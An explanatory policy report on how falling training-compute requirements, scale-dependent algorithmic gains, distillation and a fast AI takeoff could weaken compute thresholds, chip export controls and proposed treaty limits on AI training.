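# How falling compute requirements weaken AI compute thresholds during a fast takeoff

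## What do compute thresholds and chokepoints control?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule applies to an AI model or to the process of making one. Governments began adopting such thresholds in 2023, and advocates of stricter control have since proposed treaties based on them. Related policies restrict who can buy advanced chips or would require inspections of large data centers. All of these policies are based on the observation that the most capable AI systems have needed very large amounts of scarce equipment to build. The amount needed to reach any fixed level of capability is shrinking, and governments need to know how much control they would keep if it shrank very fast.

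### Training, inference and the GPU-month

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights or, more broadly, parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and usually needs less computing. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. A cluster is a group of chips wired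 together to work on one job.

Most controls target training because inference, which means running the finished model, takes far less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Anyone can download the weights of the top open-weight models, which take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A company still needs vast numbers of chips to run a model for hundreds of millions of users, but one person running a copy needs only a few.

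The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP count the total work done. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, set out two ways to find the total. One works from the hardware:

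C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak the chips achieve.

By this formula, one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center GPU, performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month of training. The European Commission (2025) puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion operations a second in its guidelines for AI developers. Chips never sustain their peak, because they wait for data and for one another. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a utilization of 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 10,000 GPU-months, such as 10,000 GPUs for one month or 2,500 for four. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about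 100 GPU-months.

The unit is approximate. Utilization usually ranges from 20% to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, which could halve the figure or raise it by half. Newer chips also do more work in a month than an H100. These errors matter little here because the limits under discussion differ by factors of ten.

The other method works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find corrections to the parameters takes about four. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report is only about 6%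 higher. In the unit above, the run took 38,000 GPU-months, or a little over two months on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used.

### Why regulators count training compute

The main reason is that training compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute, model size and data grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. The model's abilities improve less smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had almost no ability to do arithmetic, but that ability jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, roughly 20 GPU-months.

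*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists further practical advantages of measuring training compute. A developer can easily calculate the figure before training starts, because it has to plan the size of the model and the data before committing thousands of GPUs. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin. Outsiders can also check the figure. A regulator can compare an estimate based on the hardware used with one based on the model's design and ask about any discrepancy, and a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer can train a model to do badly on a capability test, but it can't easily game a compute measure, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

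Compute thresholds also exempt small developers. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 an hour for an H100, 10,000 GPU-months cost about $13 million. They estimate about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, assuming chips run much nearer their peak. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, from a dozen developers. It knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. But the exemption shrinks as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

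The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, so compute is a very crude proxy for danger. They propose using it only as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and basing decisions about safeguards on the test results. This works well where a mistake means some paperwork for a developer, but it does little for a rule that relies on the threshold itself to keep dangerous models from existing.

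### Duties, bans and chip supply

Rules that use compute differ in what they control. The mildest rules attach duties to a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A 2023 American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it. Such rules inform regulators about large training runs but don't stop them.

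Some proposals go much further and ban training above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. According to Barnett, who works at MIRI, such a ban would require states to move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews treaty proposals and finds bans set anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with monitoring that begins at clusters as small as 16 H100s.

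The limits on training runs and on cluster size have to be set together. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need more than five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a dangerous model required that much compute and the requirement then fell tenfold, the same cluster could train it in about six months. Barnett says a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and whatever developers can train below the limit is harmless. Falling requirements undermine both conditions. A government can respond by lowering the limit and inspecting smaller clusters, though this becomes more expensive and intrusive, and Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough.

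Controls on chip supply limit how many GPU-months a country or company can assemble, and they don't require counting FLOP per model. They work through chokepoints, which are scarce inputs that few firms can provide. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones: the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Export controls exploit this concentration, but some chips still get past them. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

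The table converts the main limits into GPU-months.

| Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-months | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 | Monitoring begins in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal |
| 10^23 | 100 | EU criterion for a general-purpose model |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | Training ban in the same institute's proposal |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
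| 10^26 | 100,000 | Reporting under the revoked American order |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | Highest ban in the treaty proposals |

### The curve of capability against compute

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models built with the same methods and data lie roughly along a rising line. Better methods or data let developers reach each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the whole line to the left. Epoch AI calls the size of this shift the compute efficiency gain, and multiplies it by the compute actually used to get "effective compute". With a gain of ten, a training run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the capability that once took 10^25 FLOP.

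A compute threshold is a vertical line on this graph, and the level of capability above which a model could do great harm is a horizontal line. A well-set threshold crosses the curve where the curve meets the horizontal line, so that every dangerous model is regulated. Once the curve shifts left, some models above the horizontal line are to the left of the threshold, so they are dangerous but the threshold doesn't cover them. If the dangerous capability took 10,000 GPU-months at the outset, one tenfold efficiency gain reduces that to 1,000, and a second reduces it to 100.

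The leading developers benefit from the same shift, and they have generally used it to build better models instead of ones that need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the newest and strongest models for years, even as any particular capability becomes achievable with less compute than the threshold. That may be enough for a regulator who wants early notice of what is coming, but not for a treaty meant to keep a specific capability out of everyone's hands.

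The line's slope can also change as the line moves. Some improvements in method are scale-dependent, meaning their gains grow with the size of the run. These make the line steeper, and a small developer may get little from them.

### Takeoff and the central worry

Heim and Koessler foresaw that efficiency gains would weaken thresholds, but they expected any change in the link between compute and risk to come gradually. It would come quickly in a takeoff, a period when AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI systems do much of the AI research. These systems improve AI software, and the better software yields smarter or more numerous AI researchers, which speed up the research further. If this loop runs on better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Controls on chip supply would do little to slow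 it directly, since it requires few new chips.

Timing makes the difference. With a tenfold gain each year, a capability would take two years to slide from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, long enough for a regulator to notice and amend a threshold. A takeoff might cover the same distance in weeks. The worry that follows from this is a chain of claims:

1. Better methods and data keep lowering the training compute that a given capability requires.
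2. The savings reach runs of a hundred GPU-months or fewer, as well as the giant runs of the leading developers.
3. Distillation, which trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, hands capabilities to developers who could not have produced them from scratch.
4. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, helps the result run on machines too small and common to monitor.
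5. Developers can spread a run that is still large over many sites, each below the size that brings inspection.
6. Dangerous capabilities consequently remain with the leading developers only for a short time.
7. Automated research compresses years of this erosion into weeks, and governments cannot lower thresholds or find hidden clusters at that speed.

The claims can fail separately, with different results. If efficiency gains mostly favor large runs, chip controls keep much of their effect even during a takeoff. But if distillation works well enough, a small developer with access to a stronger model's outputs doesn't need a breakthrough in efficiency, because someone else has already paid to train the stronger model.

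## How fast is the training compute for a fixed capability falling?

The training compute needed to match a given AI capability falls several-fold every year. Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, a range wide enough to decide whether a threshold lasts for years or for months. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, it halves every T months:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3× a year, it halves every 7.6 months. At 10× a year it halves every 3.6 months, and at 60× every 2.0 months. The fall from 10,000 GPU-months to 100 would take a little over four years at 3×, two years at 10× and 13 to 14 months at 60×.

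### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers disagree partly because they use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods and data bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute.

Anyone with good records can observe catch-up progress directly, by noting when a model first reached a capability and how much compute later models needed to match it. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well, for example, 2023 methods would have worked with 2025 compute budgets, and nobody trained such a model. Researchers usually extrapolate from families of smaller models instead.

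Catch-up can be much faster because a follower knows that the capability is possible, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the top models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, and the compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Efficiency mattered far more for reaching a score of 15%, after a correction for guessing. The smallest training run by a major developer that reached this score shrank 50-fold, from about 125 GPU-months to 2.5. Since a model had already passed 15% in January 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 5.7 a year.

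With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, or more than 50× a year. From the same starting point, the model that used the least compute would have needed about half a day of training on a single H100. That is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch, so distillation, tuning to the exam or faulty compute records probably explain part of the reduction.

Catch-up is the rate that matters for thresholds, because the regulator faces the same problem whether a developer got below the limit through a new algorithm, a published recipe or a stronger model's outputs. Studies of frontier progress often exclude distilled models for good reason, but a study meant to inform thresholds should include them. Frontier progress matters more for predicting when a new capability will first appear and for judging how far automated researchers could get with a fixed stock of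 chips.

### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure catch-up is to choose a fixed level of capability and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line. The slope gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

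*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher calculated a separate rate of decline for each capability level on the index. The median was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was about 60×. After allowing for other evidence, Scher's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

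Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests. In this comparison, training compute fell at a rate of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more inference compute on the same tests, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Other pairs give absurd results. If a later model matches an earlier one with r times less compute after m months, the implied yearly factor is

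g = r^(12/m)

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. With r = 5 and m = 1, the formula gives 5^12, or a 244-million-fold improvement a year. xAI had used far more compute than OpenAI needed, and the formula counts this existing difference between the companies as a month of progress. If the models had been released a year apart, the same saving would give an improvement of 5× a year.

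Scher's data contain a similar pair of models. At one level of the index, the series starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained with much less compute. Partly for this reason, the compute requirement at that level seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. Excluding that level lowers Scher's weighted average from about 60× to about 25×. The median, 16×, hardly depends on such outliers, so it is the more trustworthy of the two headline figures.

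The method is also biased because it selects the model with the lowest recorded training compute. A compute estimate that is too low can therefore set the trend, while one that is too high is usually excluded. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year because a couple of models had wrong compute figures.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried a similar calculation on ten overlapping ranges of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method too unreliable for their main estimate and used it only as a check.

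### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write an equation that relates compute, capability and time, and fit it to many models at once. This uses every model in the dataset, including those that set no record, but the answer depends on whether the equation is right.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They took a standard scaling law and let better methods stretch both parameters and data as the years pass:

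L = A / (P × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the model's prediction error, t is the time in years, and P and D are parameters and training tokens as before. The constants A, B, α and β describe how error falls as models and datasets grow. The rates a and b describe how quickly better software makes parameters and training tokens more effective. If a is 0.5, a model with a given number of parameters performs after one year as if it had e^0.5, or 1.65, times as many. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g = e^(a+b) each year.

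"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated the trend from 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of English text. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× fall each year, which most people round to 3×. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. The trend is partly an extrapolation even within that period, because it implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

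*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* updates the approach. Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly, because models soon reach the maximum score. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models, using the models that had taken several tests to link the tests together. They then assumed that

S = k × ln C + b

where S is capability and C is training compute. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the software. To find k they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data, and they had twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. These gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and since a rise in b can replace compute at the rate set by k, the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

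The estimate depends almost entirely on those twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. When the slope is low, extra compute seems to improve performance only a little, so the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to software. Across all the families, the rate ranges from 1× to 50× a year. An ordinary regression on all the models together gives 20×, but compute and software improved at the same time over these years, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression.

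Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. If ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%, then

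growth of software = (growth of horizon / ε) − growth of compute

with each growth rate in logarithms. They estimated ε from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and arrived at about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 37×. The time horizon reflects a finished model's performance, so this figure includes gains from post-training. It too relies on very few model families.

All three equations assume no differences between developers. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, concedes that this assumption is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of it, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of those papers estimated. Mertens and colleagues gave each major developer its own efficiency term and found that some got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were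 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last parts of their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared rate was roughly 3.5× a year.

That is close to the older estimates, but it is a poor guide to how fast the quickest developers could catch up. Someone trying to get under a threshold would use the best training recipe available, and an average developer's recipe may be far worse. It is uncertain how quickly the best recipe reaches other developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its innovations secret, or develop ones that work only with its own models and hardware, in which case smaller developers would improve more slowly than the leaders.

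### A long comparison and a synthesis

Comparing models released several years apart avoids the worst problems of annualizing. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro. Ho uses the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the same improvement would have taken without better software. Over the five years between the models, the saving averages 2–5× a year. A month's error in the dates would barely change this result, but it is based on only one pair of models and one exam.

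Ho's essay also reviews the published estimates. His best guess, after allowing for post-training, is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in compute per year | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) | 8.4 months |
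| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1×–50× (across model families) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16×–60× | 2×–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Review of published estimates | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) | 3.6 months |

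Other estimates tend to be lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The price of running models provides a rough cross-check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the price of achieving a given benchmark score by about 3× a year.

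Research from later in 2026 has not narrowed the range. In October, Tadepalli (2026) drew on the existing estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and found that they still differed by an order of magnitude. In Tadepalli's model, the rate at which training compute falls is the largest source of uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would occur. As of late November, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its own work, contained no overall estimate newer than Ho's from February.

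### Why the range stays wide

Better statistics alone won't fix this, because the data are poor. A usable data point needs a release date, a capability score and a compute figure, and leading developers rarely publish compute figures. Scher's trend lines often rest on five to eight models each, and some on only two or three. Several important models are missing, including OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It has no reliable public compute estimate, so the trend can't reflect any reduction in compute it achieved.

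Post-training causes errors in both directions. The 2024 estimate leaves out its benefits, so it understates the total improvement. Epoch AI has separately estimated that early reasoning models' gains on some science and math tests were equivalent to those from a tenfold increase in compute. Most newer datasets include those benefits but count only pre-training compute, so they understate how much compute recent models needed. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models in his data. Grok 4 was an exception, and the error will grow if more developers devote a larger share of their compute to post-training.

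Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which can raise scores more than general ability. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading companies report results with ones on which they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, on a scale where the best models gain 0.55 a year, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Tuning therefore probably explains only a small part of the measured progress, though the test would miss any tuning that improved performance on benchmarks in general without making models more useful.

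There may also be no single rate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, which suggests that the compute needed for a top score was hardly falling. In math reasoning, the best attainable score kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found faster shared progress on a math benchmark (11×) than on the general exam (7.5×). The rate may also vary with the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual statistical model as misspecified because past gains have mostly favored large runs.

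Compute thresholds are meant to contain particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but none of these estimates measures those skills separately. The general figures may be too low for these skills if they improve the way math has, or too high if they depend more on stored knowledge, which seems to need large models.

The 3× figure is a poor planning assumption for policy because it mostly reflects pre-training before 2024 or the progress of an average developer. About 10× a year is a reasonable central guess for catch-up, and 60× is a pessimistic case that the evidence doesn't rule out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 3,800 GPU-months. Two years later, matching it would take about 420 GPU-months at 3× a year, 38 at 10× and one at 60×. All three are below the 1,000 GPU-months at which MIRI's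 proposed treaty would ban training, but only the 60× figure is below the 10 GPU-months at which the treaty's monitoring would begin.

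## Do the savings reach small training runs, or only large ones?

The projections for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp assume that efficiency gains work as well in small training runs as in large ones. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the measured progress came from a few improvements that help large runs more than small ones. If so, small developers have gained far less than the headline rates imply, and thresholds weaken more slowly.

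### Taking a modern model apart

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain that gain. They began with ablation experiments, in which they swapped one component of a modern model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. The model was a Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, but a tiny one with 3.6 million parameters.

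Most of the components mattered little, and no single change improved training efficiency by a factor of 4 or more. A newer method of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function made it 1.17 times as efficient. Changing the schedule that controls the size of each training step made a difference of less than 5%. The Adam optimizer, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, made training 1.67 times as efficient as its predecessor did.

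The gains also didn't multiply. Reverting four components together reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects. Removing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once. In these small runs, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer. For improvements they didn't test, published estimates are about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better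 datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with the run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. The runs each used about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. One H100 could do the largest run overall in about 42 minutes.

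The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. If the gain G is a power of the run's compute C, then

G(C) = G₀ × (C / C₀)^s

where G₀ is the gain at some reference size C₀. The two measurements give the exponent:

s = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.42, or about 2.6. The fitted curves imply a similar exponent of 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), because the part of the error that training can remove falls with compute C as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

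If a future improvement had the same exponent, its gain would grow 2.6× with each tenfold increase in run size. A run of 10,000 GPU-months is a thousand times larger than one of 10 GPU-months, so its gain would be 2.6^3, or about 18, times as large. If the improvement gave the smaller run a 5× gain, it would give the larger run about 90×.

Gundlach and colleagues found only one other change, a new scaling rule, whose benefit depended strongly on scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of data they trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones. The choice of optimizer and the other updates to the Transformer gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

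The rest of the argument is extrapolation. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2023. At that size, the switch from the LSTM to early Transformers contributes 725×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. These multiply to about 7,000×, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for almost 90% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A revision in November 2026 lowered the total to 3,360×. Either total accounts for most of the 22,000× on a logarithmic scale, so progress of under 100× in small runs is compatible with progress in the thousands at the frontier.

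Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the estimated gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP comes from extending the curves to over a million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Over that range, small errors in the exponent change the result greatly. Starting from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP, an exponent of 0.42 gives about 14,000× at 10^23, while 0.3 gives 1,600×. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Researchers long believed that an older optimizer was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference. The evidence that the Transformer gains more at scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the gain.

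### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction and applies it to hardware controls. It calls an advance compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance gives large benefits at high compute but does little at low compute, or even makes the model worse.

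They first estimated gains from published results. The compute-dependent advances generally gave larger gains: 20–50× for the Transformer, 7–11× for mixture-of-experts and about 5–7× for sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. Two compute-independent advances, rotary embeddings and layer normalization, gave about 1.7× each. The Transformer figure comes from translation tests at around 10^19 FLOP, so it provides a rough check on the LSTM experiments at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gain of about 91× for 2017, so their curve may already be somewhat too steep at that scale, although the translation tests compared the Transformer with different models.

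Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one technique at a time and counted how many training steps the model needed to match the baseline. In the table, a figure above 1 means a saving. For techniques that never matched the baseline, the figure is based on the best result they reached.

| Technique | Classed as | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
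|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two dependent techniques improved with model size, but only from harmful to neutral, so the experiment never reached the scale where they should help. The supposedly independent techniques lost much of their advantage in the larger model. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs can't establish a trend, but some techniques may help small runs more than large ones, a possibility neither category covers.

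Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls would slow AI progress but not stop it. A developer short of chips could still find and use compute-independent advances, and models could improve without crossing a training threshold. The controls would affect the larger, compute-dependent advances more, because developers need big runs to test and exploit them. Well-funded companies also keep an advantage in finding small-scale improvements, since they can run more experiments.

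Their main real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama 3.1 model of similar or lower performance. That elevenfold saving shows how much a developer under export controls can achieve. But the DeepSeek-V3 run still took about 3,800 GPU-months, so it provides little evidence about what a hidden cluster of 16 chips could do.

### Why thresholds might last longer

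Scale dependence changes how far a new method lowers the compute needed for a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability takes 10,000 GPU-months, and a new method is 100 times as efficient in runs of that size. If the gain were the same at every scale, the requirement would fall to 100 GPU-months. With an exponent of 0.42, the gain in a 100-GPU-month run is only about 14×, which isn't enough. The new requirement R has to satisfy

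R × 100 × (R / 10,000)^0.42 = 10,000

This gives R ≈ 390 GPU-months. The reduction is 26-fold, so an efficiency estimate from the largest runs would overstate the threshold's erosion about fourfold. A second improvement of the same kind would increase the error.

Part of the measured progress may not erode a threshold. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterward changed only the size of their runs, efficiency measured against the LSTM would still have risen every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The compute needed to train a Transformer to a given capability would not have changed. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models at the compute frontier. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer, the models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM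 and 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer. A regulator who sets a threshold today has to worry about improvements on today's methods, which already include the gains over the LSTM.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research group Forethought, applies this to the treaty that MIRI proposes. The treaty's case for restricting AI research rests partly on a 3× yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Forethought argues that this rate would be too high if training runs stopped growing. Using an earlier version of the LSTM study, it compares the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025, which were 21,400-fold at the compute frontier and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. A hard limit on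 the size of training runs would therefore hold up better than MIRI assumes, with less need to police research.

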